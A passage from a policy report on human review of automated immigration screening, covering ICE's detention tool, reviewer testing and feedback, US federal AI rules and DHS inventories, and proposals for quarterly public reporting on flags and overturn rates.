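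An officer who sees a real case only once every two or three months also has little chance to learn what one looks like, and the rarity makes careful reading seem pointless. Which way she errs depends on the blame attached to each mistake. She may learn that clearing everything goes unpunished if nobody ever checks her work, or she may uphold everything that looks odd if a colleague lost his job over one missed case.

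The effect of time pressure is unclear. Koulish and Calvo thought that a heavy workload could reduce dissent, since writing an objection takes time, but could also make officers rely more on their instincts. In the data, busier ICE offices had a smaller unexplained gap in dissent under version 2.3 and a larger one under version 6.3. In the later period, workloads also rose steeply as the election approached, so the effects of workload and politics are hard to separate.

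The officers' behaviour shows that paperwork doesn't always discourage disagreement. Like the Home Office's enforcement tool, the ICE tool required people to explain a rejection, yet officers still objected to a fifth of the low-risk cases under version 6.3. They were evidently willing to write an explanation when they cared about the result. The requirement probably has more effect on an officer with mild doubts about a stranger's file.

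Production targets can further discourage an officer from asking someone what they meant by a flagged post. If managers count the files she closes, she gets credit for accepting or rejecting the flag but none that day for asking, even though asking would settle the matter.

### Remedies and what they cost

In one design, the reviewer reads the file and records a provisional decision before seeing the software's flag. The flag therefore cannot influence her first reading, and the agency has a record of how often it changed her mind. Wilson and colleagues treat the order of these steps as one of the basic choices in designing such a system.

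As with Canada's triage, reviewers can guess the result if the agency sends them only flagged files. Mixing in one unflagged file for every flagged one prevents this but doubles the review time. Hiding the result doesn't suit watchlist matches, because the analyst can't tell whether Mariam is the person on the list without seeing the list entry.

**Showing evidence instead of a score.** After ICE's 2015 edits, an officer who saw only "high flight risk" could not have noticed that the label's meaning had changed since the month before. If the screen had shown "entered the country in March 2014", the officer could have asked what that had to do with running away.

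Showing officers the facts behind a flag adds little review time if the software can retrieve them. Snow lists officials' understanding of a tool among the conditions that influence how they use it. When a language model writes the explanation, each claim should link to the passage it came from. These explanations do not prevent an officer who understands the evidence from judging it with prejudice.

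ICE already had a second reviewer, the supervisor. After June 2017, supervisors made the review more one-sided because they stepped in more often when an officer had released someone. Even a second reviewer who works separately from the first gives the person under review little protection if both want the result the agency prefers.

An agency can save time by sending only upheld flags to a second reviewer. If the first reviewer upholds 100 of 1,000 flags and each check takes 20 minutes, the first reviews take 333 hours and the second reviews take 33. The second reviewer can catch mistaken refusals before they are issued, but not dangerous applicants whom the first reviewer cleared.

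Managers slip test files with known answers into the ordinary queue so they can measure how often reviewers catch wrong flags, which an overturn rate doesn't measure. Reviewers also see true cases more often than they would without the planted files.

The number of test files needed depends on how precisely the catch rate must be measured. If a reviewer catches a share *q* of *n* planted errors, the margin of error is roughly 2√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). With 100 files and a catch rate near 50 percent, it is about 10 percentage points either way. At 20 minutes each, 100 files take 33 hours, or 2 percent of a reviewer's working year. A team of 20 could share the files and measure the team's average in the same total time, although five files each would be too few to measure any one person's rate well.

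The set of test files must include right flags as well as wrong ones, or reviewers will learn that they can pass by rejecting every flag. Managers can test for uneven treatment by planting pairs of files that differ only in nationality. The main weakness of these tests is that reviewers may recognise invented files and take special care with them.

Reviewers can't improve if they never learn how their cases turned out. Wilson and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to machines such as remotely controlled robots, whose sensors send back data after every movement. Systems that produce decisions about people usually lack this feedback, so a visa officer usually hears nothing more about a case after sending off her decision.

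An agency could tell a reviewer about some outcomes, such as which name matches turned out to be false or which visitors overstayed. It can rarely tell her which refusals were wrong, because it can't see what those applicants would have done if admitted. Similarly, ICE can't observe whether a person it detained would have fled. Feedback that covers only people the agency admitted or released can reveal decisions that were too lenient but not those that were too strict, so it may make reviewers stricter. An agency can balance this feedback with the results of appeals, blind second reviews and planted test files.

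Hausman cites Mummolo's research on street stops by the New York police. After the department began requiring more documentation for stops, officers made fewer of them, and a larger share of their searches found contraband. This suggests that the extra work led officers to skip the stops they had the weakest grounds for. Street stops differ from immigration screening, but the finding supports asking immigration officers to write a specific reason whenever they uphold a flag. If only a small share of flags survive review, as in the European passenger data units, writing the reasons would take little time.

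None of these remedies would have stopped ICE from changing the tool in June 2017. They can show whether reviewers catch errors under a given set of rules, but officers loyal to their managers would still have followed the new settings.

### The argument over mandatory review

Supporters of a legal duty to review flags argue first that a person can notice when a flag makes no sense in a particular case and call to check, while software uses only the fields it receives. Such a check might have saved Manoj Mashatti's student record.

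Supporters of human review also argue that someone must be responsible. A court can make an official testify about why he revoked a visa, as happened with John Armstrong in Boston, but it can't cross-examine a software score. An applicant can also explain herself to a reviewer with real authority, and some people would want that even if the software made fewer mistakes.

In a 2022 article, Ben Green rejects the premise behind policies of this kind, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Wilson and colleagues quote him as calling it an "uninterrogated assumption." He saw no empirical evidence that legally requiring a reviewer improves results. He argues that the requirement can do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed tool by pointing to the reviewer as a safeguard, then avoid responsibility for the damage by blaming the reviewer.

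Wilson and colleagues call the resulting assurances "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They add that the GDPR can reward the practice, because an agency with a nominal reviewer may have fewer obligations to the applicant than one with no reviewer.

ICE's tool supports much of Green's argument. Officers and supervisors could override any recommendation, and they entered their reasons when they did. This was a strong form of human review in principle, but managers still halved the number of releases by changing the software. ICE could nonetheless have said truthfully that a person made each decision.

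The same records also contain some evidence in favour of human review. After June 2017 the tool could no longer recommend release, but about 5 percent of decisions still ended in release. Each of those releases required a person to depart from the tool's recommendation or decide a case it had referred. If ICE had kept the tool and abolished the review, those people would probably have stayed in detention. The written dissents also gave researchers much of the evidence they now use to criticise the system.

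Green can accept both points, because he objects to the decision to adopt a flawed tool. He wants agencies to produce evidence before deployment that a tool is suitable and that the proposed form of oversight works. To test a visa flag, an agency could give past applications with known outcomes to three groups of officers: one working without the software, one seeing its flags, and one seeing its flags and the evidence behind them. For each nationality, the agency would compare how many wrong flags each group upheld and how many real cases each group missed.

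A single test of human review could soon be out of date, so there is good reason to repeat it after every important change and to keep measuring in ordinary use. ICE used 19 versions of its tool in a little over four years, and its officers' behaviour changed with the political calendar even when the tool stayed the same. Even a test that will go out of date is worth running, because an agency without a baseline can't tell when the review has got worse.

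Testing how well reviewers recognise threats is harder because threats are rare. If one applicant in 10,000 is a threat, a test with 10,000 past files will contain only about one. Planted cases help only if the agency can anticipate what the next attacker will look like. The test can still measure how many harmless people reviewers refuse by mistake, which is the error the duty to review mainly exists to prevent.

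The department might also object that delay harms people, because without the tool officers go on deciding alone, with whatever prejudices they have. The Obama administration adopted the detention score because it distrusted its officers' instincts. A flawed tool with an imperfect reviewer could well be fairer than an officer with no tool, but the department would need the same comparison of mistakes under each arrangement to support that claim.

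The staff time that comparison requires is a weak reason not to do it. At 20 minutes a file, three groups of officers could each review the same 1,000 past applications in a total of 1,000 hours, while reviewing the flags in the hypothetical program with ten million applicants takes more than 33,000 hours every year.

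## United States rules on government AI and the annual inventories

US federal policy already requires some of the pre-deployment testing that Ben Green calls for. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set out the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum officials usually call M-25-21. These rules replaced similar ones from the Biden administration. An agency's AI use case inventory, the yearly public list of its AI uses, is the main way outsiders learn whether it follows the memorandum. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so Mariam could not ask a court to enforce it.

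### What counts as high-impact AI

A use of AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the country and, in law enforcement, social media monitoring and face matching. Translation is also presumed high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision. Software that translated Mariam's Arabic post into English could therefore fall under the rules even if a person had found the post.

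An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. The fact that a person makes the decision is not enough, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But Vought gave no test for "a principal basis". If a learned model rated Mariam as high risk and an officer refused her after an interview, the agency could say that the refusal rested on the interview. The agency could test that claim by having other officers decide the same files without the rating, but the memorandum does not require it.

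Like the EU's AI Act, the US rules also exclude software that only follows rules written by people. They therefore probably don't cover simple watchlist matches or the points system that ICE used for detention decisions. If the 2025 check of 1.3 million foreign students against police records was a plain database search, as the court papers suggest, it is probably excluded too, in which case ICE would not have had to list it in any inventory.

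The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence work or classified information. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact rules. This exemption matters for visas because the National Counterterrorism Center, which helps screen travellers, is an intelligence agency. The State Department calls every visa decision a national security decision, but that alone does not exempt its software, because the exclusion depends on the kind of system.

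### The seven minimum practices

Agencies must follow seven practices for high-impact AI.

| Practice | What the agency must do | How much room it has |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system before use, under conditions close to real ones | No required accuracy |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, and have an official sign to accept the risk | The independent reviewer works for the same agency |
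| Monitoring | Keep checking for harm and for changes in performance | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train operators regularly on the specific system | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and a fail-safe | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeal | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | "Where appropriate" |

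The impact assessment comes closest to what Green wants, because the agency must compare the expected benefit with its existing process. A trial with officers working with and without the tool would do this well. However, the agency may use "qualitative analysis" instead of measurements, so a few paragraphs about saving time might be enough. Canada publishes its impact assessments, but Vought does not require US agencies to publish theirs.

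The oversight requirement leaves open whether a person must check each flag before it counts against someone or only review the system from time to time. It also sets no minimum for the reviewer's time or information. For appeals, an agency may adapt an existing process, and the State Department might argue that a supervisor's review of a visa refusal is enough. The seven practices don't require the department to tell Mariam that AI contributed to its decision, so she might not know she had anything to appeal.

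Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. An agency can avoid the practices by running the tool as a pilot of limited scale and duration, which the chief AI officer must certify. The officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency under pressure to make more arrests could read that second ground broadly, but the officer must make the waiver decision personally, review it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days.

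### What agencies must put in an inventory

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to publish their latest inventories by 28 January 2026. For each use, an agency describes the problem, the expected benefits and the system's outputs, and names any vendor. It also lists any demographic variables, such as age or sex, that the model explicitly uses. For high-impact AI in full operation, the agency must also answer questions, most of them multiple choice, about testing, monitoring, training and appeals.

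An agency can complete the whole form without saying how many people the software flagged, how many flags were wrong, how often reviewers rejected flags or who reviews the output. It can also answer "yes" to the question about appeals regardless of how many people know about the process or have appealed successfully.

Agencies may report 20 common office uses collectively, including summarising long reports and drafting documents, which saves paperwork. But if a consular officer asked an office chatbot to summarise Mariam's posts and then refused her a visa because of the summary, that use could be high-impact, in which case the department would have to report it separately. It would do so only if someone noticed that the chatbot had become part of a visa decision.

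### What DHS has disclosed

The number of AI uses that DHS reports has grown quickly. Immigration Impact, an immigration policy site, counted 39 uses at the department's immigration agencies in the 2023 inventory and 105 active ones in the 2024 inventory. Much of that increase probably came from new OMB instructions to disclose more. Growth since then seems to reflect more of an actual increase in use. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that ICE's total nearly doubled between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, to 51, while CBP listed 83.

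DHS published its 2025 inventory on the January deadline. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS classed 51 active uses as high-impact and determined that another 46, though presumed high-impact, were not. For most of the 46, it argued that the software only supported decisions. One of the 46 was ELITE, Palantir's tool for helping deportation officers extract information from documents such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE produces only addresses in a standard format. But an address can determine which home officers visit, so an error can send them to the wrong family.

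DHS had used this kind of reasoning before. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, criticised the department's 2024 inventory for treating some uses of AI as having no impact on rights because a person reviewed the output, even though the output might be used in an investigation or prosecution.

DHS revised its 2025 AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline for the minimum practices. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the two versions. Several entries concern vetting or tracking noncitizens.

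The Consular Consolidated Database entry is closest to Mariam's case. USCIS officers use the tool when they screen visa applications, and it uses facial recognition to detect fraud. DHS moved it out of the high-impact category, explaining that it is an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. This is plausible if an officer only looks up an old application. It is less convincing if the software matches Mariam's face to a photograph filed under another name, because the match itself suggests fraud. It would then matter how often such matches are wrong and whether an officer compares the photographs. Under the new classification, DHS no longer has to answer the form's questions about monitoring and appeals.

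CBP also downgraded its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool, but gave no reason and deleted its previously published answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, called this possibly "the most troubling entry in the set". Unless CBP published its reasons elsewhere or had legal grounds to withhold them, the deletion seems to conflict with the duty to publish a summary.

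ICE's "Hurricane Score" rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while living in the community during their immigration cases. ICE had used it since February 2019 and classed it as high-impact, but the July inventory lists it as retired. Agencies only have to list a retired use for one more year. After that, anyone ICE monitored more closely because of a high score would have to find an old copy of the inventory to learn that the score existed.

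ICE also moved its licence plate reader from full operation back to a pilot, which can exempt the tool from the minimum practices, and removed its answers about safeguards. It had listed the tool as operational since September 2025. ICE gave no reason for the change, though there may be a good one, such as a decision to limit the tool to a few offices.

Other entries were wrong or incomplete while the tools were in use. In January, DHS listed ICE's translation software for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but the July inventory dates its deployment to June 2025. Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents check a person's face or fingerprints against government records, had been in use since May 2025. Eight months later, ICE had not finished its impact assessment or set up an appeal process, but it was not yet breaking the rules because the deadline was still more than two months away.

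By July, DHS had generally filled in the missing answers about safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what had happened between April and July to the tools that had lacked this information. If the safeguards were late, DHS should have switched the tools off in April, but if it had met the deadline and was just slow to update the list, its only failure was poor reporting.

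### Social media tools and the State Department

The public evidence that AI searches social media is stronger for CBP than for the State Department's Catch and Revoke program. 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* quotes a CBP document on Fivecast ONYX, a product that collects public online content in close to real time. According to the document, the product is meant to improve CBP's "tactical targeting, analysis and vetting capabilities". This description does not show whose posts the product collects, what an analyst sees or how often the analyst dismisses a result.

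Readers also can't easily tell from the inventories which tools act without human intervention. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that at least 58 project descriptions mentioned automation, but DHS listed only one project as significantly affecting rights or safety without human intervention. The others may be classified correctly, since automation can be as harmless as sorting email, but the descriptions are too vague to tell.

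The Department of State's *AI Inventory* (2024), its most recent readily available list, includes routine tools such as a bot that fills in procurement records. The *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) shows 51 uses at the State Department, which classed none of them as affecting rights or safety. DHS placed 34 of its 183 uses in that class. The State Department's zero could mean that no AI influenced visa decisions in 2024, or that the department read the definition narrowly.

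The 2024 inventory does not show whether AI reads students' posts for Catch and Revoke, because that program began in 2025. If the department did use AI for the program, it would first have had to report the tool in the 2025 inventory, unless an exemption applied.

According to the Department of State's *Compliance Plan with OMB M-24-10* (2024), a central office compiles the department's AI inventory from bureaus' responses to a yearly request, and the chief data and AI officer checks each entry with the person responsible for the tool. This check should catch mistakes in the descriptions but is unlikely to find a tool that nobody reported.

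The division of work between DHS and the State Department creates a further gap. DHS runs most of the known visa screening software, but a consular officer at the State Department makes the decision. DHS can therefore say that its output is not a principal basis for the decision, and the State Department can say that it has no software to report. OMB could close this gap, much as the EU's Court of Justice did in *SCHUFA*, by telling agencies to judge a tool by its effect on the final result, whichever department produced that result.

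### Secrecy for law enforcement

Agencies may leave an AI use out of the public inventory if freedom of information law would let them withhold it. That law protects, among other things, police techniques that people could evade if they knew the details. If only some details are sensitive, OMB requires the agency to publish the rest. OMB also bars agencies from hiding a use to avoid embarrassment or conceal a violation of law.

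In its 2024 inventory, the Department of Justice withheld some information as sensitive to law enforcement but said it preferred to release entries in part rather than omit them. It listed 240 uses of AI and classed 124 of them as affecting rights or safety. Those figures suggest that an agency can disclose much about police software without making the software useless.

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts set up to advise the president, has proposed narrowing the exception. The case for this is good because knowing that CBP scans social media does little to help a traveller avoid detection, whereas a published list of search terms would help. A narrower exception could keep the terms secret and still require CBP to disclose that the tool exists, whom it covers and how people can contest a result. The main objection is that a tool's existence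 can be sensitive, for example if it reads an app that smugglers believe to be private.

An agency that withholds AI uses from its public inventory could still publish how many it has withheld. OMB requires a count only for withheld uses that have a waiver. Without a count, readers cannot tell whether the agency left out one use or 50.

### New York's short-lived duty to review

New York State briefly had a much stronger law. The New York State Assembly's *LOADinG Act* (2024), short for "legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government", would have required "continued and operational meaningful human review" whenever state agencies used automated systems in decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare. It covered software that applies written rules as well as machine learning, so an equivalent federal law would have applied to the student records search.

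The Act defined meaningful human review as review, oversight and control by people who understand the system's risks and limits, are trained to use it and have the authority to change the result. Like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the definition set no minimum time for a review, and it did not mention the evidence the reviewer sees.

Agencies would also have had to assess each system at least once every two years, test it for bias and stop using it if the assessment found discriminatory results. They would have had to send the assessments to the governor and legislature and publish them, with an explanation of how they decided on any redactions.

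The duty to review in New York's LOADinG Act never took effect. The governor signed the Act in December 2024, and the duty was due to start a year later. On 14 February 2025, however, she signed an amendment that removed both the duty and the assessments, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 822* (2025), state agencies instead publish lists of the software they use for employment decisions, and the state keeps a yearly inventory of AI that directly affects the public. Like the federal inventory, it leaves out basic rule-based systems.

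New York legislators tried again in 2025 with a second act that required disclosure and impact assessments from government agencies across the state. The governor approved it on 19 December, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025). Less than three weeks later, its sponsor introduced the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8831* (2026), which would repeal most of the new act and require local bodies such as cities and school districts to list their employment software "to the extent feasible". Neither act would have applied to visas or border control, which are federal matters.

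### Who can check an agency's answers

Agencies write their own inventory entries, so readers need someone else to confirm that the testing or appeal process in an entry exists. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can demand an agency's evidence, but it also wants agencies to adopt AI faster, and it answers to the same president as they do. Each impact assessment must have an independent reviewer who did not help develop the tool, but that reviewer works for the agency that wants to use it.

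The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and is independent of the agencies it audits, examined the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including that 15 of them correct or complete their inventories. The review compared the inventories with the reporting rules. Checking whether a safeguard works takes more effort because auditors have to look at individual cases.

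Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, can do this. The DHS inspector general's staff did it when they checked analysts' notes on flagged visa applications, although they had to drop another test because CBP records were missing. An inspector general or GAO can recommend that an agency stop using a tool but cannot order it to, so their influence depends on publicity and on whether Congress acts.

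Two other bodies focus more directly on people's rights, but both lost much of their capacity in 2025. In March, DHS moved to eliminate most of the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigates complaints about the department. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs across the government, lost its quorum in January when President Trump removed three of its members. Unless both have since recovered, a traveller has few places to take a complaint about a flag, and GAO and the inspectors general must do much of the checking.

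GAO could do a useful audit by sampling ten of the 50 or so AI uses that DHS classes as high-impact, and ten that DHS presumed to be high-impact but then excluded. For each, auditors could ask for the test results, the signed impact assessment if there is one, and 50 recent cases in which the software flagged someone. At 20 minutes a case, reading all 1,000 cases would take about 333 hours, or roughly two months for one full-time auditor. The excluded uses deserve the closest look because DHS has published the least about their safeguards.

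## Quarterly public reports on automated screening

Regular public reports could supply the numbers that the AI inventories leave out, such as how many people the software flags and how often reviewers disagree with it.

### Who has asked for the figures

No bill in Congress appears to require quarterly public reports on automated visa screening, and no politician or organisation seems to have published detailed text for one. The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 report on visa powers gave Congress options that included wider court review and limits on revocation, but not a duty to publish figures. Supporters of quarterly reports have so far made only a general demand, so they have not had to decide what an agency would count.

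Members of Congress have asked for some of the figures. In a June 2025 letter (U.S. Senate, 2025), five senators asked the State Department and DHS whether they used AI to review applicants' social media, and how many people they had turned down "solely or primarily" because of social media screening since December 2015, by year and type of applicant. DHS replied but ignored a request for information on how effective its past monitoring had been, according to *Wyden, Markey Urge Trump's CBP to Reverse Course on Proposed Rule* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026).

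CBP had proposed making visitors from visa-waiver countries, who need an online permit called ESTA, disclose five years of social media history. In a May 2026 letter, six senators asked for the current ESTA denial rate and an explanation of how CBP would use the posts (U.S. Senate, 2026). Even a full answer would have covered only one moment, so it couldn't have shown whether the screening was getting better or worse.

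The phrase "solely or primarily" also makes the 2025 question easy to answer without revealing much. The senators cited a 2016 memo in which USCIS acknowledged that it had not denied any benefit "solely or primarily" because of social media in its pilot programs. Officers often have several reasons for a refusal, so an agency could truthfully answer "none" even if posts had influenced hundreds of decisions. It would be better to ask how many flagged people and how many similar unflagged people the agency refused, because answering that requires no judgement about an officer's main reason.

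Such figures can affect policy. In 2021 OMB rejected a DHS plan to collect social media identifiers on immigration forms because the department had not shown that the information would be useful. Regular reports would let outsiders examine whether screening already in use produces useful information.

### The advisory committee's annual usage reports

The closest thing to a worked-out proposal came from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC). NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024) recommended that law enforcement agencies publish annual "summary usage reports" on AI that affects people's rights or safety. The reports would form part of the AI inventories. For each tool, an agency would have to publish at least:

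- a description of the tool, how often staff used it, in what context and for what purpose, and how many users there were in each role
- its total yearly cost, including any grants and private donations that helped pay for it
- the same usage figures for work done on behalf of other agencies

The last item would be useful for visas, where two departments share the work.

NAIAC wanted the Justice Department to set more detailed requirements for each kind of tool. For facial recognition, agencies would count searches by type of offence, image source and the searcher's role. For gunshot detectors and other software that flags suspicious patterns, they would report the total number of alerts and, where relevant, the cases that followed.

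Visa screening software works much like an alert system, so a report that followed this model would probably give the number of flags and perhaps the investigations they led to. It would not have to include how many flags were wrong or how many the reviewers set aside, so readers would learn how much the agency used the software but not how well it worked.

The focus on usage came partly from a visit to the Miami police, described in FedScoop's *How often do law enforcement agencies use high-risk AI?*. Members of NAIAC's law enforcement subcommittee asked how many times a year the department used facial recognition and were told "around 40". Jane Bambauer, the law professor who chaired the subcommittee, said this changed her impression because it showed that the police were not tracking everyone everywhere. That reasoning works for a tool that an officer chooses to use in a particular case.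 Visa screening runs on every application, so the number of flags is more informative than the number of uses, which simply equals the number of applications.

Anthony Bak, a subcommittee member and head of AI at Palantir, thought the figures would also let readers notice immediately if an agency had promised to use a tool only for certain crimes but was using it for a much broader range. Similarly, if a visa department justified reading posts as a way to find terrorists, the published grounds for refusal would show whether most of the refusals that followed were for something else.

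At its meeting on 5 April 2024, the subcommittee discussed whether agencies could produce such reports. According to NAIAC's *Law Enforcement Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2024), many vendors could automate the figures, but getting local, state and federal agencies to count in the same way might be difficult. Bak wanted the reports to be a "very low lift" for agencies. Benji Hutchinson of Rank One Computing, which sells facial recognition software, agreed that the technical side was not very complex and expected standardisation to be the hard part. Both men worked for companies that sell to law enforcement, so they knew what the software could record, but they would not have had to reconcile different departments' records.

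All six members present voted for the recommendation, three were absent, and the full committee approved it in May. OMB does not seem to have acted on it, since its instructions for the 2025 inventories require no usage counts. The recommendation would have covered ICE and CBP as law enforcement agencies, but probably not the consular officers who decide visas. A member of the public wrote to ask the subcommittee to include intelligence agencies that work with the police, but the final text covers only law enforcement agencies, so it leaves out the National Counterterrorism Center.

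### Quarterly reporting in other laws

The European Union already has a law requiring quarterly figures on ETIAS, its planned screening system for visitors who don't need a visa. Once ETIAS starts, Article 84 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) will require eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, to publish every quarter how many applicants of each nationality received a travel authorisation and how many did not, with the grounds for refusal. eu-LISA must also count the authorisations that officials later annul or revoke, and publish an annual report.

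These are all outcomes, and Article 84 does not require eu-LISA to publish the number of hits, as flags are called in ETIAS. Adding it would make the statistics much more useful, because readers could then work out how many flagged applicants officials cleared. The software issues an authorisation automatically when it finds no hit, so practically every refusal begins with a flag. Suppose the software flags 50,000 of 1 million applicants and officials eventually refuse 8,000. They must have cleared the other 42,000, or 84 percent of those flagged. eu-LISA could still publish the number of hits, because the Article sets out only what the statistics must show "in particular".

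eu-LISA must send the EU institutions statistics on the watchlist two years after ETIAS starts and every two years after that. The European Commission must evaluate the whole system after three years and every four years after that, including the screening rules and the number of hits in two Interpol databases. If ETIAS starts in spring 2027, the first watchlist statistics will be due in 2029 and the first two evaluations in 2030 and 2034. A screening rule that wrongly flagged one nationality could therefore run for three years before the Commission had to evaluate it.

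Section 803 of a 2007 U.S. law, passed in response to the 9/11 Commission, required privacy and civil liberties officers in several departments to report every quarter. In July 2014, Congress replaced "quarterly" with "semiannually" in the U.S. Code, and the Justice Department's list of its reports, *Reports*, notes the change. DHS's civil rights office was soon covering two quarters in each report, though its web page was still titled *CRCL Quarterly Reports*.

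Section 803 reports describe the office's own work. They might mention a traveller's complaint about a flag, but they do not give the number of flags. The office also needs enough staff to write them, which DHS's 2025 staff cuts put in doubt.

The same chapter of federal law, the U.S. Code's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Protection and Oversight* (2017), also requires agencies to report on data mining, broadly the search for patterns in large databases, which is closer to screening. Biometric Update's *DHS-wide biometrics programs, issues, detailed in data mining report to Congress* describes one of DHS's annual reports, which covered changes to its programs and gave examples of their effectiveness. Examples can't show how often a program is right. If software flagged 10,000 people and three were smugglers, an agency could describe those three and leave out the other 9,997.

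The *Guaranteed Refugee Admission Ceiling Enhancement Act* (GRACE Act), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, comes closest to quarterly reporting on security checks. It would set a minimum yearly goal of 125,000 refugees. Within 15 days of the end of each quarter, the president would have to publish how many refugees the country had admitted, in total and by region. A second quarterly report would cover "enhanced security checks", which the bill defines to include screening applicants against public social media. That report would go only to two congressional committees.

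The second report would still leave out the most useful number, the total number of refugees of each nationality for whom officials requested an enhanced check. It would count only those who passed and those whom the country then admitted. If 500 Syrians passed, Congress would not learn whether officials had requested checks for 600 or 6,000. The bill also requires approval, denial and hold rates by nationality, but those rates cover all interviewed refugees, whether or not they had an enhanced check.

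The GRACE Act also contains a percentage that would be misleading, because it divides the number of people who passed an enhanced check in one quarter by the number officials have cleared so far in the fiscal year. If officials clear 1,000 refugees every quarter and 200 of them had an enhanced check, the figure falls from 20 percent in the first quarter (200 of 1,000) to 5 percent in the fourth (200 of 4,000), even though the screening hasn't changed. Using the same period for both numbers would fix this.

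### What a useful report would contain

An agency could cover the main points with nine kinds of information.

| Information | What readers could learn |
|---|---|
| People screened, flagged and reviewed | How much the software flags, and how many flags are still waiting for a reviewer |
| Overturn rate | How often reviewers disagree with the software |
| Adverse decisions, with and without a flag | Whether flagged people get worse results |
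| Appeals filed and won | Some of the mistakes that reviewers missed |
| Review time | Whether reviewers could have read the files |
| Results by nationality | Whether errors fall more heavily on some groups |
| Audit of upheld flags | How many wrong flags reviewers approve |
| Audit of unflagged cases | Whom the software misses |
| Changes to the software or its rules | Why the other figures moved |

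The agency should give separate figures for watchlist matches, written rules and learned models, which the error figure for European passenger data combines. The agency should count both people and flags, because one traveller may have four flags and a reviewer may clear all of them at once.

When reporting adverse decisions, the agency would have to separate final refusals from cases still in "administrative processing". Otherwise Mariam would count as refused even if she got her visa two months later. The agency should report the delay as a separate figure.

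A low number of successful appeals may only mean that people can't appeal. Most applicants refused by a US consulate have no formal appeal, so the State Department could report zero successful appeals even if many of its decisions were wrong. Readers would need to know how many affected applicants had a right to appeal and how many used it. Where no appeal exists, the department could report how many refused applicants later applied again and received a visa. A later approval wouldn't always mean the first refusal was wrong, though, because some applicants will have changed jobs or found better documents in the meantime.

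The agency should report the median review time as well as the average, because a few long reviews can make the average misleadingly high. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each of 900 flags and two hours on each of another 100, the average is more than 12 minutes but the median is 30 seconds. The agency should also report the time for each kind of flag separately, since some take much longer to check than others.

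The share of flags that reviewers set aside can differ between nationalities for more than one reason. If reviewers set aside 60 percent of the flags on Egyptians and 20 percent of those on Norwegians, the software probably flags too many harmless Egyptians, perhaps because their names resemble more watchlist entries. If the percentages were reversed, the flags on Egyptians might be more accurate, or reviewers might be harsher towards Egyptians. An audit of upheld flags on both nationalities could show which explanation is right.

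Auditing unflagged cases works well only for fairly common problems. If 1 percent of unflagged applicants have submitted a false document, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about ten of them. But in the hypothetical visa program with 10 million applicants, the software missed 100 dangerous people among about 9.9 million it did not flag. Auditors would have to read about 99,000 files to expect to find one. A sample of 1,000 would very likely find none, so an agency should not present that result as evidence that the software misses no one. For rare dangers, planted test files are a better, though limited, way to look for misses.

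The change log would take little work to produce. Without a note that ICE changed its detention tool in June 2017, a reader who saw releases fall by half might have concluded that ICE was suddenly arresting more dangerous people.

### Following people from the quarter of the flag

Reviewers often decide a case in a later quarter than the one in which the software flagged it. If an agency divides the flags set aside this quarter by the flags raised this quarter, it compares different groups of people.

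Suppose reviewers eventually set aside 20 percent of each quarter's flags, half of those in the same quarter and half in the next. The software normally flags 10,000 people a quarter, but a new rule raises this to 30,000 in the second quarter, and the agency then withdraws the rule.

| Invented example | People flagged | Flags set aside during the quarter | Rate if the agency divides the two | Rate for people flagged that quarter |
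|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Second quarter | 30,000 | 4,000 | 13% | 20% |
| Third quarter | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 20% |

Reviewers treated every group of people the same way, though the fourth column makes it look as if they became less willing to reject flags and then much more willing. The agency would avoid this false impression by following everyone flagged in a given quarter until their cases close and updating that quarter's results in later reports.

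The disadvantage is that the newest figures are always incomplete. Just after the second quarter, the agency could report only 3,000 of the 6,000 flags from that quarter that reviewers would eventually set aside, so it should also publish how many cases are still open. The first overturn rate could also be higher than the final one, because reviewers may clear obvious name mix-ups within a day and leave the difficult cases for later.

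### Two agencies with the same overturn rate

Even a correctly calculated overturn rate can't show whether reviewers catch wrong flags. In the next invented example, two agencies each flag 20,000 people and set aside 1,000 flags, all of which were wrong.

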